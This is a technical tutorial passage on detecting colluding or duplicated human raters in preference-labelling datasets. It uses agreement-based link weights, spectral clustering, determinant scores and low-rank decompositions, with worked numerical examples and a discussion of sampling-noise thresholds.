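The rank-one pattern implies that multiplying the Ana–Ben entry by the Chloe–Dev entry gives the same result as multiplying Ana–Chloe by Ben–Dev. Both products are 0.0768. If Dev copies half of his labels from Chloe, his accuracy stays at 70% and none of the entries with Ana or Ben change, but the Chloe–Dev entry rises from 0.16 to 0.58. The first product then becomes 0.278, while the second is still 0.0768.

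Jaffe and colleagues turned this check into a score for every pair of sources. They work with covariances, which are mean products after subtracting each source's average label. If $r_{ij}$ is the covariance of sources $i$ and $j$, the score is

$$s_{ij} = \sum_{k,l \neq i,j} \left| r_{ij} r_{kl} - r_{il} r_{kj} \right|$$

The score must sum over many other raters because, with only four, the mismatch in the example could equally well mean that Ana and Ben are colluding. With many raters, the Chloe–Dev entry causes a mismatch in nearly every set of four that contains both of them, while the Ana–Ben entry causes few unless that pair is also dependent. Jaffe and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions such as groups of equal size, dependent pairs all score higher than independent ones if the raters are accurate enough and the dependence is strong enough. They then use the scores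 as link weights.

In practice, the matrix of agreement rates between honest raters is only close to rank one. Limited overlap adds noise to every entry, and people may also be better at recognising one label than the other. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) allows for this difference between labels by giving each rater a full confusion matrix. Apart from the diagonal, honest raters' agreement rates then form a matrix of rank at most $K^2$ for $K$ possible labels. For preference data this is four, which is still very low for a matrix of 200 raters. The method looks for raters who fit the low-rank pattern and treats the others as suspect.

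### Choosing the link weight

Using the agreement rate itself as the link weight would make accurate raters look like colluders. The table below compares several possible weights on three pairs of raters. In the copying pair, one rater copies half of their labels from the other. The figures assume that raters choose each label equally often and that the majority answer is correct.

| Link weight | Honest pair, both 95% accurate | Honest pair, both 70% accurate | Copying pair, both 70% accurate |
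|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 90.5% | 58% | 79% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.58 |
| Correlation of labels | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.58 |
| Mean product minus $a_i a_j$ | 0 | 0 | 0.42 |
| Accuracy-corrected kappa | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Both choose the minority answer | 0.25% | 9% | 19.5% |

Raw agreement ranks the accurate honest pair above the copying pair. But it is adequate for finding accounts that submit identical labels, especially if raters have similar accuracies and the comparisons are hard enough that independent raters often disagree.

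Cohen's kappa is the standard correction for chance agreement. It takes the agreement above chance and divides it by the most there could be:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{expected}}{1 - \text{expected}}$$

The expected agreement is calculated from how often each rater uses each label. If two raters each favour the new model's answer 90% of the time, they would agree on 82% of comparisons even if their choices were unrelated, and kappa corrects for this. But when the vendor shuffles the answers and records which position the rater chose, a rater normally picks each position about half the time. The expected agreement is then about 50%, and kappa is about equal to the mean product $c_{ij}$. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), which compares measures of similarity between language models, lists Cohen's kappa among those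 that do not adjust for accuracy. The correlation of labels does not adjust for accuracy either, though it does remove each rater's overall leaning towards one label.

The common component is the agreement that the raters' accuracies explain. Subtracting it gives the excess mean product, $c_{ij} - a_i a_j$, which is zero on average for independent raters whatever their accuracies. It is usually the best choice for detecting partial copying among raters of mixed ability.

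Exam researchers have used a similar weight to look for cheating. Monteiro, Silva-Pereira and Severo (2018), in *Investigating the existence of social networks in cheating behaviors in medical students*, analysed 7,403 exam papers from 1,487 students. For each pair sitting the same exam, they predicted the number of shared correct answers from the two students' scores and measured how far the actual number exceeded the prediction. After correcting for the number of pairs tested, they flagged 151 pairs involving 200 students. Linking the flagged pairs produced a graph with six groups in which every member was linked to every other, the largest with five students. The researchers had seating plans for two courses with flagged pairs, and all seven flagged pairs in those courses had sat next to each other. This suggests that the excess can detect real copying, although seven pairs is a small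 sample.

Subtracting the common component requires an estimate of each rater's accuracy, which can come from gold questions or from the matrix itself. In the earlier example with three copies and two honest raters, gold questions would put every $a_i$ at about 0.4. The expected mean product is then 0.16, so the copies have an excess of 0.84 with one another and all other pairs have none. To estimate accuracy from the matrix, the analyst finds the values of $a_i$ whose products best fit all the entries. This method fails in the same example, as the Dawid-Skene estimates did.

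Gold questions can also mislead when comparisons vary in difficulty. Suppose everyone gets half the comparisons right and is right 60% of the time on the other half. Overall accuracy is 80%, which predicts 68% agreement, but independent raters would agree on 76%, so every honest pair appears to have 8 points of excess agreement. Values fitted to the matrix account for this excess because it affects all pairs equally. The matrix is therefore the better source when most raters are independent, and gold questions are safer when a group might make up a large part of the workforce.

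The accuracy-corrected kappa uses the same formula as Cohen's kappa but computes the expected agreement from accuracies. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) introduced it as "error consistency", a way to compare the mistakes of image classifiers with those of people. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, prove that if two sources are equally accurate, and one copies a fraction of the other's answers and answers the rest independently, this kappa equals the copied fraction. In the table, it is 0.50 for a pair that copies half.

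Kappa is less suitable for building a whole graph. Klein and colleagues show that its maximum value is limited when two raters differ in accuracy. A rater who is right 90% of the time and one who is right 60% of the time must disagree on at least 30% of comparisons, so their kappa cannot exceed 0.29. Kappa is also undefined if both raters are always right. Its estimates are noisy too. In simulations with a true value of 0.5, the 95% interval was about 0.2 wide even with 400 items. For two raters who are right 95% of the time, the formula divides the excess mean product by 0.19, which magnifies any sampling error about fivefold. An analyst can avoid most of these problems by building the graph from the excess mean product, then using kappa to estimate how much a suspicious pair copied.

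Agreement on minority answers deserves extra weight because independent raters seldom share them. *Scaling up Copy Detection* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with websites that list US state capitals. Two sites that shared three wrong capitals and one right one, and differed on a fifth, had a 0.004% probability of being independent. For two other sites that shared four right answers, the probability was 79%. Copying makes any match more likely, but it increases the chance of a shared mistake much more.

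Shared wrong answers are less distinctive in preference labels because each comparison has only one wrong answer. Suppose two raters are each right 80% of the time, and a copier would copy 80% of labels. Under the formula that Li and colleagues use, a shared wrong answer multiplies the odds of copying over independence by 4.2, and a shared right answer multiplies them by 1.2. With fifty possible wrong answers, a shared wrong one would multiply the odds by about 200. Minority agreement is still useful when many raters label each comparison and the suspected group is small. With three raters per comparison, two colluding accounts are always the majority, so their shared mistakes never appear as minority answers. People with the same unusual taste also share minority answers, so giving those answers more weight is particularly likely to link them.

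### Weak links and missing pairs

Two raters who share three comparisons and agree on all of them have a mean product of 1, the highest possible value. Independent raters with 80% accuracy would agree on all three 31% of the time. If the analyst used mean products as edge weights without adjustment, the strongest links in the graph would mostly connect raters who share very few comparisons.

One solution is to require a minimum number of shared items before calculating a pair's agreement. *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (Cook, Vasilakes and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that draws graphs of annotators and lets the user set this minimum. EffiARA treats agreement with others as a sign of reliability, so it should not be used unchanged to look for collusion. A minimum also discards all the evidence from pairs below the cut-off.

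A gentler solution is to shrink weights that rest on few comparisons. Yuan, Li and colleagues, in *Sybil Defense in Crowdsourcing Platforms*, do this in a method called SADU, which multiplies the mean product by a reliability factor. For $n$ shared comparisons, the factor is

$$R(n) = \frac{2}{1 + \theta^{-n}} - 1$$

where $\theta$ is a number above 1 that the analyst chooses. The factor starts at 0 and approaches 1 as $n$ grows. With $\theta = 1.3$ and three shared comparisons it is 0.37, so the pair that agreed on all three gets a weight of 0.37 instead of 1.

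That value of $\theta$ is probably too generous for preference data. It gives a factor of 0.99 at 20 shared comparisons, when the mean product of two honest raters with 80% accuracy is still typically off by about 0.2. With $\theta = 1.02$, the factor is 0.20 at 20 comparisons and 0.96 at 200. The error falls slowly as shared comparisons increase. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues, 2019) shows that halving the error in the estimated frequency of a pair of answers takes about four times as many shared items.

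Subtracting $a_i a_j$ from the mean product before shrinking it keeps the expected weight of an honest pair at zero, whatever their overlap. Applying the factor to the raw mean product instead would give honest pairs with more overlap heavier links. With $\theta = 1.3$, two honest raters with 80% accuracy would have an average weight of 0.13 after three shared comparisons and 0.36 after twenty. A search for groups might then pick out people who happened to work on the same batches.

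Pairs with no shared comparisons need similar care. In a matrix of raw mean products, a zero means two raters agree exactly half the time, which is less than most honest pairs do. Entering zeros for missing pairs would therefore make those raters look unusually different. SADU leaves such pairs out when it averages the similarity between two groups. In a matrix of excess mean products, a zero means no evidence either way. It is a reasonable default there, but it makes a group in which few pairs share comparisons look weaker than it is.

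Statistical methods can fill the gaps, but this does not help to find colluders. Ibrahim and Fu (2021), in *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, propose designating some annotators to label items in common with others. If rater $i$ overlaps with designated rater $k$, rater $j$ overlaps with designated rater $l$, and the designated raters overlap with each other, the idea reduces for preference labels to

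$$c_{ij} \approx \frac{c_{ik}\, c_{jl}}{c_{kl}}$$

This works because the unknown reliabilities of $k$ and $l$ cancel, but it assumes that $i$ and $j$ are independent. If they are two accounts of one person who is right 80% of the time, and the designated raters are right 90% of the time, the formula gives $0.48 \times 0.48 / 0.64 = 0.36$. That implies 68% agreement for two accounts that would agree on everything. The formula is useful for calculating how often independent raters should agree, and designated raters are a good way to estimate accuracies. Measuring how often a particular pair actually agrees requires giving both raters the same comparisons.

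For the same reason, the vendor should assign comparisons to raters. Dalvi and colleagues observe that people on crowdsourcing platforms often choose which items to rate. Someone with several accounts could then avoid using two of them on the same comparison, and the graph would lack data on the pairs of accounts that matter most.

### Ties and answer order

Some interfaces let raters call a comparison a tie. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) codes a tie as 0, between -1 and +1, and notes that human preference datasets seldom allow ties. Under this coding, a tie adds nothing to the mean product even if both raters choose it, so the measure can't detect copied ties. If ties are common, the analyst should treat them as a third label and count how often the raters' labels match. When ties are rare, shared ties can be quite informative. Two independent raters who each declare ties on 5%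 of comparisons would both declare one on 1 comparison in 400, or somewhat more often if some comparisons are obviously close.

Raters who share a habit can also look like they are colluding. Suppose two raters each read 70% of comparisons, judge those with 80% accuracy, and click the left answer on the rest. If both see the answers in the same order, they agree on 63.3% of comparisons. If the platform shuffles the order separately for each rater, and the analyst counts agreement on the answer chosen rather than its position, they agree on 58.8%. Shuffling once per comparison is not enough, because both raters would still see the same answer on the left.

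When the order of answers is shuffled separately for each rater, raters who copy from a shared list such as "left, right, right" will agree on only about half of their answers. The platform should therefore record the order each rater saw, so that the analyst can also measure agreement on positions, which will be almost perfect among these raters.

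## Finding groups with eigenvectors, step by step

Once the rater graph has weights, the analyst needs to find sets of raters with unusually heavy links among themselves. Checking every possible set is impractical, since 200 raters can form 1.3 million sets of three and more than $10^{16}$ sets of ten. The analyst can narrow the search with a few eigenvectors. Each eigenvector is a list with one number per rater, and members of a group tend to have similar numbers.

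Suppose eight accounts have labelled the same large set of comparisons, and each is right 70% of the time. Accounts A, B and C belong to one person, who submits identical labels from all three. Accounts D to H belong to five other people, who judge independently. A, B and C always agree with one another, and every other pair agrees on 58% of comparisons. These figures exclude sampling error, so any difficulty in finding the copies comes from the method, not from a lack of data.

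### Degree, Laplacian and eigenvector

Take the agreement rate as the link weight $w_{ij}$ for now. The degree of a rater is the total weight of that rater's links:

$$d_i = \sum_{j \neq i} w_{ij}$$

A has two links of weight 1 and five of weight 0.58, so its degree is 4.9. D has seven links of weight 0.58, so its degree is 4.06.

Now give every rater a number, $f_i$. The normalised Laplacian is a matrix that turns this list of numbers into a new one. It replaces each rater's number with the difference between that number and the weighted average of the other raters' numbers:

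$$(Lf)_i = f_i - \frac{1}{d_i}\sum_{j \neq i} w_{ij} f_j$$

For a few special lists, every new number is the old one multiplied by the same factor. Such a list is an eigenvector of the matrix, and the factor is its eigenvalue. For example, if every rater has the number 1, every rater matches the average and all the differences are zero, so a list of ones is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.

A more useful list has 1 for each copy and -0.724 for each honest rater. The weighted average of the numbers around A is $(2 \times 1 - 2.9 \times 0.724)/4.9$, or -0.02. Subtracting this from A's 1 gives a new number of 1.02. The same calculation for D gives -0.739, which is 1.02 times -0.724. This list is therefore an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.02, and its signs separate the copies from the honest raters.

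The eight raters have eight eigenvalues in all:

| Eigenvalue | How many times | What the eigenvectors distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Nothing: everyone has the same number |
| 1.02 | 1 | Copies from honest raters |
| 1.14 | 4 | Honest raters from one another |
| 1.20 | 2 | Copies from one another |

An eigenvector with a low eigenvalue gives similar numbers to raters joined by heavy links. In the extreme case, the graph splits into pieces with no links between them, and each piece can have its own number, shared by all its raters. *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (von Luxburg, 2007) proves that the eigenvalue 0 occurs exactly once for each piece.

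### The standard algorithm

Spectral clustering uses the eigenvectors with the lowest eigenvalues to sort raters into groups. Shi and Malik, in *Normalized Cuts and Image Segmentation*, developed one version to divide pictures into regions. They used one eigenvector to split the picture in two, then repeated the process on each part. The version that von Luxburg recommends uses several eigenvectors at once:

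1. Choose a weight of zero or more for every pair of raters.
2. Calculate the degrees and the normalised Laplacian.
3. Find the $k$ eigenvectors with the lowest eigenvalues, where $k$ is the number of groups wanted.
4. Treat each rater's $k$ numbers, one from each eigenvector, as the coordinates of a point.
5. Sort the points into $k$ groups with the k-means algorithm.

K-means starts with $k$ provisional centres and assigns every point to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its points and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. In the example, with $k = 2$, the copies are all at (1, 1) and the honest raters are all at (1, -0.724), so k-means separates them easily.

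*On Spectral Clustering*, by Ng, Jordan and Weiss, uses a symmetric form of the Laplacian with the same eigenvalues and rescales each rater's coordinates so that every point lies at distance 1 from the origin. Von Luxburg warns that this rescaling can magnify meaningless small coordinates when a rater has a very low degree, as raters with little overlap often do. But Ng and colleagues argue that a method without rescaling may do badly when some groups have much heavier connections than others, which also happens in rater graphs. For a few hundred raters, running both versions takes little time, and a group that appears in only one of them deserves less trust.

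The analyst must still choose $k$, usually with the eigengap heuristic. This sorts the eigenvalues in increasing order and sets $k$ to the number that come before the first large jump. If the first three eigenvalues are close to 0 and the fourth is 0.8, $k$ is 3. Von Luxburg finds that the heuristic works well when groups are distinct but gives ambiguous answers when they overlap.

The rule fails in the eight-rater example. The eigenvalues jump from 0 to 1.02 and then rise only to 1.14, so the rule puts all eight raters in one group. An analyst who asked for two groups would get the right ones, but would have to know that number already, because the eigenvalues don't indicate it.

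### What the algorithm is trying to minimise

The copies barely show up, even though they agree perfectly, because the algorithm approximates the best way to cut the graph in two.

The cost of a cut is the total weight of the links that it severs. Shi and Malik point out that simply looking for the cheapest cut tends to split off small sets of isolated nodes. The cheapest cut in the example removes a single honest rater, at a cost of 4.06. Separating the three copies severs 15 links and costs 8.7. Shi and Malik therefore compare the cost with the total degree of the raters on each side, called the volume:

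$$\text{Ncut}(S,T) = \frac{\text{cut}(S,T)}{\text{vol}(S)} + \frac{\text{cut}(S,T)}{\text{vol}(T)}$$

The copies have a volume of 14.7 and the honest raters 20.3, so this normalised cut is $8.7/14.7 + 8.7/20.3$, or 1.02. Separating one honest rater from everyone else now scores 1.13, which is worse. But putting one honest rater with the copies scores 1.07, only slightly worse than the correct division.

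Von Luxburg gives an equivalent definition of the normalised cut, based on a walker who moves at random from rater to rater, choosing each link with a probability proportional to its weight. The normalised cut is the chance that a walker starting in $S$ leaves it in one step, plus the same chance for $T$. From A, the two links to other copies have a total weight of 2 and the five links to honest raters have a total weight of 2.9, so the walker leaves the copies 59% of the time. With 197 honest raters instead of five, the walker would leave 98% of the time, because ordinary agreement with many honest raters would outweigh perfect agreement with two copies.

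Finding the best normalised cut exactly is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast on every large graph. A true cut gives each rater one of two values, one for each side. Shi and Malik relax the problem by allowing any number, which makes it manageable. The eigenvector with the second-lowest eigenvalue solves this easier problem. In the example, it happens to take exactly two values, which is why the normalised cut and the eigenvalue are both 1.02. Eigenvectors from real data usually contain a range of values, so the analyst needs k-means or a threshold to turn them into groups.

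The result can be far from the best cut. Von Luxburg describes a family of ladder-shaped graphs with some rungs missing. The best cut goes across the ladder and severs two links, but a closely related spectral method cuts lengthwise through every remaining rung, however many there are.

### Removing the common component first

Most of the weight that hides the copies comes from raters agreeing by chance or through ordinary skill. Replacing agreement rates with mean products removes the contribution from chance, leaving 1 for pairs of copies and 0.16 for all other pairs. If raters choose both labels equally often, these values are also the correlations between their labels, and the diagonal entries are 1.

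Multiplying a list of numbers by this matrix gives each rater a weighted sum of everyone's numbers, so heavy links now produce high eigenvalues instead of low ones. The highest eigenvalue is 3.24, and its eigenvector has 1 for each copy and 0.3 for each honest rater. For A, the sum is $3 \times 1 + 5 \times 0.16 \times 0.3 = 3.24$, which equals the eigenvalue times A's entry of 1.

People normally use this eigenvector to estimate how accurate raters are, not to detect copies. *Ensemble Learning with Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Models for New Physics Searches* (Alves, Almeida and Pimentel, 2026), which uses the idea to combine programs that search for signs of unknown particles, explains that the top eigenvector shows raters' relative accuracy if they err independently. An analyst who ranked the eight accounts this way would put the three copies first, although all eight are equally accurate,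 and a vendor could pay the duplicated rater a bonus as a result.

To solve the problem, we subtract the agreement expected from independent raters, 0.16, from every off-diagonal entry and set the diagonal to zero. The entry for each pair of copies becomes 0.84, and every other entry becomes 0. Multiplying the new matrix by a vector with 1 for each copy and 0 for everyone else gives $0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68$ for each copy and 0 for everyone else, so the vector is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.68. This is the only positive eigenvalue, and its eigenvector is nonzero only for the copies.

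The analyst can get the 0.16 from gold questions, or from the median entry if raters are about equally accurate. Here 25 of the 28 pairs have a mean product of 0.16, so the three unusual pairs don't affect the median. Subtracting the top eigenvector's contribution instead can fail badly. In the example, it leaves an excess of 0.06 per pair for the copies and 0.08 for the honest raters, so the honest raters look slightly more suspicious. This happens because the copies shift the top eigenvector towards themselves, so subtracting it removes most of the evidence. The same method works well with 200 raters and only three copies, where it leaves the copies with an excess of 0.82 and honest pairs with almost none.

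The Laplacian can also use excess agreement, but its weights can't be negative, so negative values are set to 0. In the example, this would leave the honest raters with no links, and the formula would divide by zero. Adding a small constant, such as 0.05, to every weight avoids this. The eigenvalues are then 0, 0.55, 1.14 (four times) and 1.44 (twice). The largest jump now comes after the second eigenvalue, by a small margin, so the eigengap heuristic correctly finds two groups. The random walker leaves the copies 12% of the time instead of 59%.

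The method has worked on other kinds of suspicious account when the weights had no such common component. Xu, Kliger and colleagues (2013), in *Revealing Social Networks of Spammers Through Spectral Clustering*, studied harvesters, which are people or programs that collect email addresses for spam. They linked harvesters that sent spam through the same servers, so two harvesters with no server in common had a similarity of zero. The resulting graph had one large connected piece and many small separate ones, which were easy to recognise as groups. The eigengap heuristic suggested dividing the large piece into 64 groups. Rater graphs rarely separate this cleanly because competent raters agree with each other even when they are strangers.

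### Small groups and concentrated eigenvectors

Even after this correction, a colluding group may not produce the highest eigenvalue. The normalised cut favours divisions with a large volume on both sides, which helps to find the main regions of a picture but not to find three accounts among 200.

Suppose the 200 raters fall into two camps of 100 with slightly different tastes. Raters agree on 60% of comparisons within a camp and 56% between camps, and one camp contains three accounts that always agree with each other. With raw agreement as the weight, dividing the camps scores 0.970, while separating the three accounts scores 0.998. The algorithm chooses the lower score, so it divides the raters by taste, even though the camps' agreement rates differ by only four percentage points. The camps still dominate after the analyst subtracts the average mean product of 0.16, because their eigenvector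 has an eigenvalue of about 8.0, compared with 1.5 for the three accounts.

But the two eigenvectors look very different. The first has numbers of similar size for all 200 raters, positive for one camp and negative for the other. The second has large numbers for three raters and numbers close to zero for everyone else. An analyst looking for collusion should therefore check how concentrated each of the leading eigenvectors is, as well as how high its eigenvalue is. If $v_i$ is rater $i$'s number, a convenient measure is

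$$\frac{\left(\sum_i v_i^2\right)^2}{\sum_i v_i^4}$$

which gives the effective number of raters in the eigenvector. It is about 200 for the camps and 3.1 for the copies. An eigenvector of pure random noise spread over 200 raters typically scores about 67. A low score is only a reason to look further, since two raters with three shared comparisons and an unshrunk weight can also produce a concentrated eigenvector.

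Von Luxburg advises against using the eigenvectors of a weight matrix to divide a graph into groups. Her reasons matter less when the aim is to find suspicious sets rather than assign every rater to a group, but they still apply. One is that a group with tight subgroups can produce several high eigenvalues, which may push a weaker group too far down the list to be noticed. Another is that some members of a group may have small numbers in the eigenvector. If A and B are duplicates and C copies only 20% of their labels, C's number will be 0.37 times theirs, and a strict threshold would miss C.

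Individual eigenvectors are also hard to interpret when groups have similar strength. If two people each ran three accounts, both groups would have an eigenvalue of 1.68, and the computer could return any mixture of their eigenvectors. One returned eigenvector might give all six accounts the number 1, making them look like a single group, while the other gives 1 to the first three and -1 to the second three. Ng and colleagues therefore warn against interpreting individual eigenvectors when eigenvalues are equal or nearly equal. Plotting both numbers for each rater would still separate the groups, with one cluster at (1, 1) and the other at (1, -1).

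### Groups that do not exist

K-means always returns the number of groups you specify. If all eight raters in the example had judged independently, the Laplacian of raw agreement would have the eigenvalue 0 once and 1.14 seven times, so no division would be better than any other. With real data, sampling error would break the tie, and k-means would group raters who happened to agree slightly more often.

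Differences in skill can produce more convincing groups, again without any collusion. Suppose eight raters work independently, and four are right 95% of the time and four 70% of the time. The accurate raters agree with each other on 90.5% of comparisons, the others agree with each other on 58%, and mixed pairs agree on 68%. The Laplacian eigenvalues are 0, 1.11, 1.13 (three times) and 1.17 (three times). The second eigenvector separates the accurate raters from the rest, so an analyst who asked for two groups would get the four best raters as one of them. Subtracting each pair's expected agreement would remove all these differences.

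Shi and Malik use a test to reject some unreliable divisions. They sort the numbers in an eigenvector into bins and divide the count in the emptiest bin by the count in the fullest. A true division should leave an almost empty bin in the middle, while a smooth spread of values fills all the bins about equally. They ignore any eigenvector with a ratio above 0.06. This threshold suits images with thousands of pixels better than graphs of a few dozen raters. The test also would not reject the division by skill, because that division is perfectly sharp.

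A better safeguard is to simulate independent raters who have the same estimated accuracies and judge the same comparisons as the real ones, then run the whole search on them. If the simulated raters often produce groups as strong as the one found in the real data, the real group is not evidence of collusion.

### Scoring pairs with two-by-two determinants

Jaffe and colleagues avoid estimating each rater's accuracy separately. They assume that every rater passes on the answer of a hidden source, possibly with errors, and that the sources are independent given the true label. An honest rater can be their own source. The source for A, B and C is the person who controls them.

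Under this model, two rank-one patterns make up the covariance matrix. One applies to pairs from different groups and the other to pairs within a group:

$$r_{ij} = \begin{cases} v_i^{\text{off}}\, v_j^{\text{off}} & \text{if } i \text{ and } j \text{ have different sources} \\ v_i^{\text{on}}\, v_j^{\text{on}} & \text{if they share a source} \end{cases}$$

In the example, every rater has $v^{\text{off}} = 0.4$, so pairs from different groups have a covariance of 0.16. The copies have $v^{\text{on}} = 1$.

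To find the groups, we need to work out which pattern applies to each pair of raters. Jaffe and colleagues prove that finding the best fit directly is NP-hard, so they score each pair by summing the absolute values of the two-by-two determinants $r_{ij}r_{kl} - r_{il}r_{kj}$ over all other raters $k$ and $l$. The determinant is zero for four honest raters. If $i$ and $j$ are copies A and B, and $k$ and $l$ are honest raters D and E, it is $1 \times 0.16 - 0.16 \times 0.16 = 0.134$. The determinant is also zero when three of the four raters share a source, so it doesn't reveal the collusion among A, B and C when the fourth rater is D.

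In a larger workforce, the differences between scores become enormous:

| Pair | Score among 8 raters | Score among 200 raters, 3 of them copies |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies | 2.69 | 5,190 |
| A copy and an honest rater | 1.08 | 53 |
| Two honest raters | 0.81 | 0.8 |

With these scores as link weights, the eigengap would not help, because the Laplacian for the eight raters has eigenvalues of 0, 1.00, 1.13 (four times) and 1.25 (twice), which is barely better than for raw agreement. Jaffe and colleagues choose the number of groups differently. They run the clustering for each possible number from two upwards, estimate $v^{\text{on}}$ and $v^{\text{off}}$ for the resulting groups, and measure how badly the model fits:

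$$\Delta = \sum_{\text{same group}} \left(v_i^{\text{on}} v_j^{\text{on}} - r_{ij}\right)^2 + \sum_{\text{different groups}} \left(v_i^{\text{off}} v_j^{\text{off}} - r_{ij}\right)^2$$

The analyst keeps the number of groups with the smallest total $\Delta$. In the example, asking for two groups separates the copies from the honest raters and gives a $\Delta$ of zero. Dividing the honest raters further would fit equally well, so the analyst should take the smallest number of groups that fits. Comparing $v^{\text{on}}$ with $v^{\text{off}}$ also helps identify the suspicious group. For the honest raters, both values are 0.4, so they agree no more within their group than outside it. For the copies, $v^{\text{on}}$ is 1 and $v^{\text{off}}$ is 0.4, so they agree more with each other than with raters outside their group.

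Jaffe and colleagues prove a much weaker guarantee for the scores than these results suggest. For exact copies who are right 70% of the time, the guarantee would apply only if there were at least 17 equal groups. The eight-rater example is far from meeting that condition, but the scores still put the pairs in the right order.

The method is limited by computing time and by the overlap between raters. For 200 raters, the scores involve about 776 million determinants. Jaffe and colleagues report that a few hundred sources take less than an hour, and that calculating only a sample of the scores would be faster. Overlap is the bigger constraint because each determinant requires four pairs of raters to have shared comparisons. If three raters are assigned at random to each of 10,000 comparisons, 78% of pairs share at least one, and the analyst can calculate only about 37% of the determinants.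 Many of those would rest on one or two comparisons per pair. The method is much better suited to data in which every rater labels a common set of comparisons.

### Separating honest raters by how their agreement is built

The procedure of Traganitis and Giannakis looks for raters who fit the honest low-rank pattern. It assumes that honest raters err independently and do better than chance, and it requires at least five of them when there are two possible labels. Colluders may depend on each other in any way, but the procedure assumes that they don't copy honest raters.

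The procedure begins by dividing the matrix of agreement rates into two parts. $C$ should have a low rank, and $S$ should be zero almost everywhere. The analyst finds the parts by minimising

$$\|C\|_* + \lambda \sum_{i,j} |S_{ij}|$$

while requiring $C + S$ to equal the measured agreement for every pair with shared comparisons. The first term, the nuclear norm, is the sum of the absolute eigenvalues when the matrix is symmetric, and keeping it small favours a low rank. The second term favours an $S$ with few entries. $S$ picks up the diagonal, along with any stray correlations. $C$ also receives estimates for pairs that share no comparisons, but these are not evidence of how often the pair agrees.

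The second stage, called self-representation, approximates each column of $C$ by combining the others. A rater's column lists their agreement with everyone. In the example, once $S$ accounts for the diagonal, every entry in an honest rater's column is 0.58. A copy's column is 1 for A, B and C and 0.58 for everyone else. Honest raters' columns are identical to each other, as are the copies' columns, so any column can be reproduced exactly from another in its group. But a mixture of honest columns has the same value in every entry, so it can't reproduce a copy's column.

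To find the mixtures, the analyst chooses a matrix of coefficients $Z$ that minimises

$$\|C - CZ\|_F^2 + \rho\, r(Z)$$

The first term measures how badly the mixtures reproduce the columns. The second penalizes large or numerous coefficients, with strength set by $\rho$. The link between two raters is weighted by the size of the coefficients between them, counted in both directions. An exact solution to the example needs no links between copies and honest raters, so the graph can split into two pieces. Spectral clustering then divides the raters into two groups.

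The clustering doesn't show which group is honest. Traganitis and Giannakis either assume the larger group is honest, or name one rater they trust and accept the group containing that rater. Using a trusted rater can work even when colluders are the majority. The procedure then combines the flagged group's labels into a single vote before estimating the final labels. Because the procedure makes only two groups, it can't show whether the flagged raters belong to one ring or several.

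Small groups can be lost at the first stage. Traganitis and Giannakis set $\lambda$ to $1/\sqrt{m}$ when all pairs of the $m$ raters have shared comparisons. Consider a group of $g$ identical accounts whose agreement exceeds the honest level by $t$. Keeping the excess in $C$ adds $gt$ to the total being minimised, while moving it to $S$ adds $\lambda g^2 t$. Moving it gives the smaller total when $g$ is less than $\sqrt{m}$. With eight raters the threshold is 2.8, so the three copies only just stay in $C$. With 200 raters it is about 14, and a smaller group would tend to disappear into $S$ before the clustering begins. This may partly explain why the procedure did worse on some datasets when only 10% of raters were adversaries, though Traganitis and Giannakis suspect the clustering stage, which can work poorly when groups differ in size. An analyst looking for a handful of duplicated raters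 should therefore check $S$ for blocks of large entries as well as clustering $C$.

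## How much overlap and how large a group the method needs

The eight-rater example used exact agreement rates. An analyst with real data must estimate them, and the errors limit which groups the eigenvectors can reveal. The limit depends on the number of raters, the number of comparisons each pair shares, the size of the group and how much its members copy.

### Why pure noise has large eigenvalues

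Suppose 200 honest raters are each right 70% of the time, and every pair shares 100 comparisons. Without sampling error, every entry in the matrix would be zero after the analyst subtracts the expected mean product of 0.16. But a mean product based on 100 comparisons is typically off by about 0.1, so the matrix contains 19,900 small random errors, one for each pair.

The top eigenvector gives each rater a number, and the squares of these numbers must sum to 1. It is the list of numbers that gives the highest total when we multiply each matrix entry by the numbers of its two raters and add the results. For a list chosen before seeing the data, the positive and negative errors mostly cancel, and the total is typically within about 0.14 of zero. But the eigenvector is fitted to the data, including the errors. With 200 numbers to adjust, its total reaches about 2.8 even though nobody has colluded.

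For $m$ raters and $n$ shared comparisons per pair, the largest noise eigenvalue is approximately

$$\lambda_{\text{noise}} \approx 2\sqrt{\frac{m}{n}}$$

Four times as much overlap halves this limit, and four times as many raters doubles it.

The same effect appears in many other kinds of data. *PCA in High Dimensions* (Johnstone and Paul, 2018) gives an example with 100 unrelated variables whose true eigenvalues all equal 1, but whose sample eigenvalues spread over an order of magnitude. *Noise Dressing of Financial Correlation Matrices* points out that a limited price history produces non-trivial eigenvalues even if the shares are uncorrelated. In real markets, according to *Maximal spanning trees, asset graphs and random matrix denoising* (2008), about 90–95% of the eigenvalues form a bulk that is mostly noise, while some of the higher ones reflect clusters of strongly related shares.

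### When a group rises above the noise

Without sampling error, a group of $g$ accounts with excess mean product $d$ between every two members has an eigenvalue of $(g-1)d$. The group is visible if this exceeds $\sqrt{m/n}$, half the noise limit of $2\sqrt{m/n}$, because noise raises the group's eigenvalue.

Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2009), in *The eigenvalues and eigenvectors of finite, low rank perturbations*, give the exact result for very large matrices. Let $\theta = (g-1)d$ be the group's eigenvalue without noise, and let $\sigma = \sqrt{m/n}$. The top eigenvalue of the noisy matrix is then

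$$\lambda_1 \approx \begin{cases} \theta + \sigma^2/\theta & \text{if } \theta > \sigma \\ 2\sigma & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The group therefore becomes detectable roughly when

$$(g-1)\,d > \sqrt{\frac{m}{n}}$$

Below this threshold, the group does not change the top eigenvalue, and the corresponding eigenvector contains almost no information about who the members are.

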